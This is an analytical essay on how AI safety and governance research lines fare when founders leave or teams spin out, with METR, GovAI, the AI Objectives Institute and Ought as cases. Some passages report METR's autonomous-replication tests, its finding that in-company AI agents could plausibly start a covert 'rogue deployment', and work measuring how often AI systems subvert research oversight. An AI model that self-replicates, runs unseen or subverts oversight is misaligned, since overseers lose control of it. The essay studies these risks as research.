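METR is an American charity, so a board oversees it. A nonprofit's board normally approves the budget and can dismiss the chief executive. It also has to find a replacement, so it will be the most important body if the originator leaves. If the originator fills the board with friends, it may have nobody able to choose a successor well. If the host organisation fills the board instead, it still controls the team.

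A team that judges companies also has to worry about its advisers' and directors' connections to them. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and was advising ARC Evals while it tested Anthropic's models. Outsiders could reasonably ask about this connection, though it isn't evidence of bias. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove in its assessments of companies.

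Abele now sits on METR's board and knows the organisation well enough to help in an emergency. But she worked closely with Barnes for about two years, which could make it harder for her to tell Barnes that it was time to hand over.

### Moving the people

The leaders of a spin-out also have to decide whether to take the whole team. The host may want to keep its best engineer, or a few people may prefer to stay with their old employer. The strongest evidence that moving the whole team matters comes from a study of inventors who lost a collaborator.

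Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, matched American patents to tax records and followed more than 750,000 inventors between 1996 and 2012. They paired each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents by the year of the death. Then they compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with the dead inventors to 13,350 who had shared one with the living inventors. The two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths before the deaths.

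Eight years later, the bereaved collaborators were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15%. The gap opened gradually, which suggests the cause was more than a few months of grief and disrupted projects.

The loss seems to have come from the end of the partnership itself. Jaravel and colleagues found that, in firms of under 2,000 employees, inventors who had worked alongside the dead person but never shared a patent with them did not suffer. They even patented slightly more, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. Among collaborators, the damage was greater for those who had done a larger share of their inventing with the dead person or had worked with them for longer. Most of the fall in patents came from joint inventions that no longer happened. The researchers conclude that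 the value of a partnership builds up mainly as two people learn to work together, rather than coming from a lucky match at the start.

The loss was about as large when one partner had worked at a university and the other at a company. This suggests that a good partnership doesn't depend on a particular employer and could survive a move to a spin-out if both people go.

A team of six has 15 possible pairs. If four people leave and two stay with the host, the four keep six pairs and the two keep one, so losing a third of the team breaks up eight pairs, more than half. Many of those pairs may never have worked together much, so the team should first look at which partnerships produce the results.

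However, the study measures what people lose when a partnership ends, not what happens when a whole team changes employer. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, is closer to that case. After corporate bankruptcies in the United States, inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents, but team inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. Selection may explain some of that gain, since a group that works unusually well has more reason to stay together and is more attractive to a new employer. Together, the two studies still make a good case for moving a team whole, at least when its members have already done several projects together.

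### Moving the contracts

A research team's contracts can be as hard to transfer as its staff. An AI company that has agreed to show unreleased models to one organisation has no obligation to show them to another, so a new nonprofit has to persuade the company's lawyers that it can protect confidential information, perhaps while it is still being set up.

METR kept its access or soon regained it. In 2023 ARC Evals worked with two companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR's staff also test the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents.

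But a separate legal body still sees only what a company lets it see, and may publish even less. METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published study. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers go faster. That may be true, but it means readers have to rely mainly on METR's reputation when judging its estimate of a twofold speed-up, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

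Holding confidential information also makes an organisation a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that gave access to public AI models through its account, and that somebody later systematically probed its public systems. After an investigation with outside consultants, METR believed that nobody had reached sensitive information. A spin-out should therefore budget for security before its first confidential contract, even though it will have the least money to spare then.

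### Securing the money

A small team pays more for independence than a large one. Suppose a host charges 10% of a team's budget for payroll, accounts and legal advice, and an independent organisation needs 1.5 staff to do the same work. If everyone costs the same to employ, the two arrangements cost the same for a team of 15. Lind's team of four would pay 0.4 of a salary inside the host and 1.5 salaries outside, so leaving would cost it more than one researcher's salary. METR now lists seven operations staff and 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders.

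In 2023 ARC Evals still needed to raise most of its funding. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* page records that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors, had recommended a grant of $220,000, and that as of July the team could use millions of dollars over the following 18 months. If we assume ten staff at $250,000 a year each, those 18 months would cost $3.75 million, and Longview's grant would cover about one month. A team in that position should probably stay on its host's payroll until it has written commitments for at least a year of funding.

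METR became legally independent before it secured large-scale funding. It describes its support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first on an institutional scale. It announced that support in October 2024, ten months after leaving ARC. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than 300 times Longview's grant. Funders may pay these commitments over several years, so METR may not have received the full amount.

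METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, which rules out many of the rich people who care most about its subject. But it does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. If a company ended that arrangement, METR could still criticise it but might have to pay much more to test its models.

### Choosing a name

Keeping the host's name after a team leaves can mislead people. If the team had kept the name "ARC Evals", a company might have assumed that ARC had approved the team's reports, and a donor might have given money to the wrong charity. The new name, METR, stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

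A team that changes its name loses some of the recognition the old one had earned. METR dealt with this simply. Twelve days after the change it was still introducing itself as "formerly ARC Evals", and ARC Evals' old web address still shows METR's pages. A team that planned to leave from the start could avoid the problem by choosing an independent name while still inside its host organisation.

### Settling the host founder's role

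The host's founder may have hired the originator, introduced the first funders and vouched for the team to AI companies. After the move, the founder can join the board, become an adviser or have no role, as long as everyone knows which it is.

Christiano advised ARC Evals in 2023 but is no longer affiliated with METR. He left ARC in April 2024, less than five months after METR separated from it. METR was already a separate legal entity by then. That month it promoted Abele from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research, but Christiano's departure did not require METR to appoint a new head.

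The founder's departure in 2024 would have been harder for ARC if the team had still been inside it, though this is conjecture. Jacob Hilton, who took over ARC, would have had to look after a second group with different goals while keeping a handful of theorists going without their founder. He and the board would have had to divide ARC's money between proving theorems and testing models. AI companies might have wanted to renegotiate their confidential agreements with ARC, because its head was joining a government agency that took a close interest in their models. If ARC had begun the spin-out that spring, it would have had to do so without the founder, the one person with authority over both groups.

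If the evaluations team had still been part of ARC when Christiano left, the most likely harm would have been a year of distraction, and closure seems improbable. Barnes already ran the evaluations with little help from the rest of ARC, and Hilton might have told her to continue. Christiano's departure might even have sped up the separation. But a year of distraction would still have mattered, because METR raised its first large grant that year and developed the measurement for which it is now best known.

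### From self-copying to time horizons

ARC Evals began with the narrow question of whether an AI could keep itself running on a rented server, earn money, buy computing power and make more copies of itself. It called this ability autonomous replication. To test for it, researchers connected a model to tools for running code and using a web browser, then gave it a task such as installing the best open-source language model it could find.

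The model proposed one action at a time. The researchers carried it out if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the result. For example, when a model tried to email a stranger, the message went to a researcher, who replied as instructed for that experiment. The best public models of early 2023 failed at fairly basic steps, but the team warned that this was weak reassurance because it had not yet trained the models further to correct their weaknesses.

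These tests needed a skilled person at nearly every step and covered one danger. METR needed many more tasks, and in December 2023 it offered outsiders rewards for difficult ones. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simplified form,

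P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model runs. When a model can do a task, it typically finishes several times faster than a person. The human times also come from capable people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

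In April 2026 Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, summarised the results.

| Model | Released | Approximate 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The same proportional rise in time horizon represents more progress in some parts of this table than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that range, so it probably represents a smaller advance than the rise from o1 to Claude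 Opus 4.6.

The last figure is also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, had already expanded METR's set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

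The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as the evaluation designs that METR's staff had to score themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests, Newsroom America reports.

A new team could inherit the original time-horizon suite fairly easily, because a computer marks most of the answers and METR publishes its analysis code. A test that relies on an expert to judge whether a design is useful is only as good as that expert. Improvements in models are pushing METR towards measurements that rely more on its own staff's tacit knowledge, which will make this line of research harder to hand on.

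METR has also added work that no task suite could cover. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) introduced regular assessments of whole companies, to find out whether the industry poses a serious risk of losing control of its AI. ARC Evals asked in 2023 whether the most advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and METR's central question is still close to that. However, METR has removed "finding new cybersecurity exploits" from its list of things AI would one day be able to do, because AI can now do it.

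### What METR has not yet tested

METR has changed leaders, but Barnes, who started it, has stayed throughout. She ran the project at ARC, and from April 2024 she was head of research under Abele. Abele had already been "working closely with Beth to make key decisions", according to an older version of METR's *Emma Abele* profile. Her background was in fluid mechanics and education, and much of her work was building and managing the team. Abele has been on leave since February 2025, though she still advises METR, and Barnes is chief executive again.

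METR coped with losing its executive director, but it did so partly by giving the job back to its originator, Beth Barnes. According to METR's *Beth Barnes* profile, she also oversees the technical team, so she may now be harder to replace than she was in 2024. Chris Painter, the president, has taken on some of the public role and gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. It is unclear how much of the research he directs.

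Several researchers could be preparing to lead METR. Megan Kinniment has led both task development and monitoring work, according to a MATS profile. The November update lists 11 contributors, with Kinniment first and Barnes last, but the order doesn't show who decided what to measure.

The verdict is "untested" because METR describes the work as having begun with Barnes's project, and she still leads it. Someone who regarded Christiano, ARC's founder, as the originator might call it "continued", since the work went on after he left. The research line has its own staff and money, has kept its central question and has produced new results for almost three years since it left ARC.

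METR could learn something about how its research would continue without Barnes while she is still there. It has nearly used up its old tasks, so somebody has to choose what it measures next. Barnes could let Kinniment or another senior researcher choose, then compare that choice with her own, as Lind did with her deputy.

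## Independent organisations under new leaders or a new purpose

We can't yet tell from METR whether independence keeps research going after an originator leaves, because Barnes is still there. Three other organisations have changed more. DeepMind hired the founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the founder of the AI Objectives Institute died suddenly, and the founder of Ought turned its main product into a company. All three organisations found some way to carry on, but this doesn't show that their research continued.

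### How GovAI lost its founder and its university

GovAI studies the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. It does not study technical alignment, but few founders' departures are as fully documented in public as Allan Dafoe's. Dafoe started the group at Yale in 2016. In 2018 it became an Oxford research centre within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects.

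In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both that job and his Oxford post, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the team responded by leaving Oxford. It had already considered independence, because a nonprofit would have much less administration and most GovAI members worked outside Oxford.

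GovAI had other able researchers, but its institutional home depended on one man's contract. This was an unusual form of key-person dependence, and neither good documentation nor a well-prepared deputy would have fixed it.

GovAI had a deputy of sorts in Ben Garfinkel, who had belonged to the original Yale group and had five years' experience when he became acting director. According to the first announcement, Dafoe would stay as a co-leader, but by the relaunch GovAI described him as president, a role in which he advised the organisation and worked on some of its research. The team raised $3.8 million that year, and GovAI told supporters that its fundamental mission had not changed.

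GovAI took three more years to become fully independent. Until 2024 the charity Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor, providing its legal entity and holding final authority through its trustees. METR, by contrast, went straight from its host to its own legal entity. GovAI's slower route let the new director concentrate on research and hiring first, but it left another charity's board in charge of an organisation that had just lost its founder.

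### What happened to the host

Leaving Oxford turned out to be fortunate. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, which drove away lead researchers and many junior ones. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

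The faculty has not explained the freeze publicly. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes an account of the administrative work needed before FHI could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. In a statement quoted in *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down*, Oxford thanked the researchers and gave no reason for the closure.

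GovAI could not have grown under such a freeze from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending in 2025 at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure. Dafoe's departure, which left GovAI without a home in the university, may therefore have saved it. But GovAI might have found another home there, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now employs Toby Ord, who used to work at FHI.

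FHI left a record of its work in Sandberg's (2024) final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he describes as an epitaph. It covers what the institute did, what it learned and what its members thought should come next. A future researcher could learn a lot from it, but FHI no longer has staff who could act on it.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

A commenter objected to Dafoe's continuing role as soon as GovAI announced it. The commenter pointed out that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the question of what tools a state could use to control AI companies. The commenter argued that if a DeepMind employee helped to run GovAI, there would be a "severe conflict of interest" in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. The commenter later withdrew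 a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the main objection.

GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, and that in its policy work it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It planned a board on which none of industry, academia or the policy world would have a majority. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the relevant decision, for instance if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were.

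GovAI later published a stricter policy, which gave Garfinkel the final say on every decision that did not belong to a board. People with a strong conflict of interest also had to not share their opinions, and GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations.

These recusal rules work well when there is a decision to stand aside from, but less well when nobody proposes the research in the first place. Suppose the staff have 20 ideas for projects and drop the two that would most embarrass DeepMind. Nobody discusses those two at a meeting, so nobody has to recuse themselves, and an outsider sees only 18 reasonable projects. A recusal rule could not prevent this, though there is no evidence that it happened at GovAI.

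Dafoe also chaired the advisory board, which was due to take legal control of GovAI once it left Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that he left when the formal board was formed that year. He is now one of more than 20 unpaid or outside affiliates, which answers the strongest version of the objection. A weaker version, which has little to do with Dafoe, remains because GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies and some of its former fellows go to work for them. But its researchers have also criticised company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model.

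### Dafoe's agenda and GovAI's recent work

GovAI's publications show how far Dafoe has withdrawn from its research. Its review of 2021 lists 24 publications by its own team, and he was an author of 13. Its 2025 report lists 28 and does not name him on any, though a few entries give only some of the authors.

It is harder to judge whether the team still works on his questions. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asked how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. He divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. The technical landscape covers what is possible, which in a city depends on things like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the competing interests of those involved, who in a city include property developers and residents. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan that they might all agree on.

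He focused on extreme risks and named four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow, or set off a war between great powers. People could build superhuman systems that did not share human values, or competition could force everyone to give up what they valued in order to keep up.

| Topic in the 2018 agenda | GovAI's work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting AI progress | Ways to track the automation of AI research; forecasts of how many very large models companies will train |
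| AI safety and what it means for governance | Advice on companies' safety policies; estimates of specific dangers |
| Inequality and lost jobs | Studies of how many of a company's tasks language models could affect |
| Public opinion | A database covering more than 200 studies |
| International security and AI races | Little in 2025, but geopolitics and military uses are among its focus areas in 2026 |
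| Ideal institutions, values and positive visions | Very little, apart from work on sharing AI's benefits between countries |

The closest match concerns AI that does AI research. In 2018 Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expected to reach superhuman ability in several important fields, potentially including AI research, within 6 to 24 months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements to show how near companies are to that situation and whether people still understand what is going on. They include how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the work.

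Chan and colleagues' central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents make 400 changes a week that somebody ought to review, and the staff review 300, leaving a gap of 100. A year later the agents make 800 changes a week, and better tools let the staff review 500. The company can truthfully report that its oversight has improved by two-thirds, yet the gap has tripled to 300. This is why Chan and colleagues want companies to track the oversight needed alongside the oversight provided.

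Two of the paper's three lead authors did the work as GovAI fellows, long after Dafoe had stopped running the organisation. He had not trained them, but he had trained the paper's senior author, Markus Anderljung, who had worked with him at Oxford.

Other work is further from the 2018 text but has a similar purpose. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which Righetti equated to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic on average. Bioterrorism is clearly an extreme risk, though it was not one of Dafoe's four catastrophes.

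Some projects have little to do with extreme risks. One compared the cost of building a data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and found similar totals. GovAI's stated mission has also changed. In 2021 it was to help "humanity" navigate the transition to advanced AI, and now it is to help "decision-makers" do so. Garfinkel says this is because AI has begun to transform the world, so governments and companies need answers to practical questions that were hypothetical when GovAI began.

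GovAI's verdict is "continued" because Garfinkel has led it since 2021, its staff choose their own problems, and most of those problems fit Dafoe's question. If Dafoe still steered the work as chair of the advisory board, the count should start in 2024, and GovAI only just passes the two-year test. "Changed" might be a better verdict if the focus on extreme risks is considered essential.

But such a broad agenda is easy to continue. Dafoe told researchers to favour questions that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to their own skills and interests, but he deliberately gave no strong advice about which questions those were. He said that perhaps the simplest rule was to begin with whatever interested them most. Almost any serious policy research on AI would therefore count as continuing the agenda. MIRI's machine-learning agenda, by contrast, had eight problems, and everyone could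 see when nobody was working on them. Dafoe's third cluster has almost disappeared from GovAI's output without anyone announcing that it had failed, and an originator who cared most about that cluster might not feel that the research had survived.

### The AI Objectives Institute after Peter Eckersley

When Peter Eckersley died in September 2022, his institute had to find a leader and interpret his aims without him, whereas Dafoe had been able to reduce his role in stages. According to IAPP, the aim was to steer AI's objectives away from single-minded, destructive forces of the kind behind the climate crisis, income inequality and extreme nationalism, not to hold AI back.

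After his death, the AI Objectives Institute published a plan that still covered both machines and institutions. Its staff argued that a solution to a problem in a technical system might also work in a social one, and vice versa. They planned to promote AI systems and institutions that people can govern, to help large groups cooperate, and to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. They did not plan to build more powerful models, or to study technical alignment except where it overlapped with those social questions.

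The best-known project was Talk to the City. People answer a questionnaire in their own words, and a language model sorts the answers into points of view and creates a chatbot to represent each one. If 2,000 residents commented on a housing plan, for example, an official could question the chatbot for worried tenants and then the one for local builders. The institute's staff suggested using it in trade unions and refugee camps. A chatbot might attribute to the tenants an opinion that none of them held, however, and the staff acknowledged that language models were not yet reliable enough for some purposes. They planned to begin with small experiments.

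Talk to the City relates only indirectly to Eckersley's aim. An official who understands what people want is less likely to pursue a narrow goal at their expense. The tool doesn't change what an AI system pursues, though, and a government could use it to sell a bad policy more effectively.

Another project, closer to the original aim, was the institute's prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, in which separate parts, some human and some AI, each handle a limited piece of a problem while people oversee the connections. The staff hoped to show that this could match a single large model on restricted tasks. They were working with David Dalrymple, who later pursued related ideas at ARIA. If those ideas succeed, ARIA's programme will probably get most of the credit.

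Deger Turan, who had taken over from Eckersley, left in 2024 to run Metaculus, a forecasting platform that had worked with the institute on Talk to the City. The institute had to replace its leader twice in about two years. It is unclear how much of the research programme continued after he left, or who has chosen the problems it works on since.

The verdict is "untested", although the label is imperfect because Eckersley died more than four years ago. His successors chose new projects under a similar purpose and explained why, which is a good sign, but most of the evidence comes from Turan's time in charge. Steady results after 2024 would change the verdict to "continued", and proof that the staff had dispersed would change it to "stopped".

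### Ought, Elicit and factored cognition

The purpose of Ought's work changed, although its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, stayed. Ought was a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small ones that different people or AI systems can answer separately. Christiano had proposed similar methods for supervising advanced AI. If every step is small enough for a person to check, people might be able to trust a chain of reasoning that is far too long for anyone to follow.

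Factored cognition resembles debate but needs much more work. In the earlier example, the judge of a debate had to check only one of the million facts behind a claim. With factored cognition, somebody has to answer all million questions and then combine the answers at every level, which is practical only if AI systems do most of the work.

Ought first experimented with people because language models were still too weak. In one experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns at a puzzle, seeing only what the previous ones had left behind. This is a severe version of the handover problem, since no one has the whole solution in mind. Models later replaced the people. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) looked for the small step at which a model's reasoning had gone wrong and improved that step alone. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25%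 to 65%.

By then Ought was also building Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Stuhlmüller became its chief executive.

He took the method with him. Soon afterwards George and Stuhlmüller (2023) published *Factored Verification*, which splits a summary into claims and has a model check each against the original papers. They estimated that GPT-4's summaries contained 0.84 invented claims on average, falling to 0.46 when the model used such checks to correct itself.

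That result is valuable to people who rely on Elicit, but it answers a narrower question than the one Ought began with. Customers want accurate summaries, while alignment researchers also want to know whether the checks would still work if the model were trying to deceive its user. These interests can conflict. If a newer model gives good answers without splitting the question, a company should probably stop splitting it to save money. But the method matters most for alignment with such models, because people are least able to check their reasoning as a whole.

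Lind's team would face the same pressure if it sold a tool for finding hidden mistakes in code. Customers would not pay to learn why hiding vanished at step 12,000 and came back, only for the mistakes the tool found. The company could reserve two of its 20 staff for such questions, under a research lead who did not answer to the product team. It would need to agree on this with its investors before taking their money.

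Researchers at Anthropic had also taken up the question. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found that when a question was split into smaller ones that the model answered separately, its stated reasoning was a better guide to how it had reached its conclusion, though its answers were somewhat less accurate. They published this before Elicit became a company, so it shows only that the idea had spread beyond Ought.

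The verdict is "moved with the originator", because Stuhlmüller took the method to Elicit and produced a new result there. It is a weak example, since the result came so soon after the move that much of the work must already have been under way. Anyone who counts only research on supervising powerful AI could reasonably call this line of research "stopped".

### Why GovAI's research lasted best

Garfinkel, like Ammann at ARIA, had worked with the founder for years before taking over, whereas Turan came from business. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, his earlier company had forecast shifts in public opinion for governments, hedge funds and retailers. Talk to the City also analyses public opinion. That may be a coincidence, but a leader from outside brings their own questions, and Eckersley was no longer there to say which ones fitted his plan.

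GovAI has since promoted other leaders from within. John Halstead arrived as a visiting scholar, got a longer post and took over the team that studies specific dangers. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as director of research. If Garfinkel left, GovAI would have at least one person with recent experience directing its work.

A founder who stays involved doesn't necessarily preserve the research question. Dafoe withdrew over three years and his question largely survived, while Stuhlmüller stayed in charge and the purpose of his work changed. Staff and funders can more easily challenge a successor who changes direction than a founder who does, because people assume the founder knows what the organisation is for.

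The source of funding probably matters more. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, already supported GovAI when the *Annual Report 2018* appeared, and later provided most of GovAI's funding. A funder that knew the staff could judge Garfinkel on years of work. Elicit's investors need the company to grow, so they have less reason to support research that doesn't improve the product.

GovAI no longer depends on a university, but it does depend on a small number of donors, and it wants to rely on them less. If a donor withdrew a grant, GovAI could still ask others for money, whereas Oxford's freeze stopped FHI from raising money from anyone.

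GovAI also had many more people to choose from than a technical alignment team would. It received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and it can hire economists, lawyers and political scientists already trained in their own fields. A group like ARC needs mathematicians who are willing to spend months learning one unusual agenda. If such a group lost its founder and its host in the same year, as GovAI did, a good board and a loyal funder might keep it open, but it could be much longer before anyone was ready to choose its next research problem.
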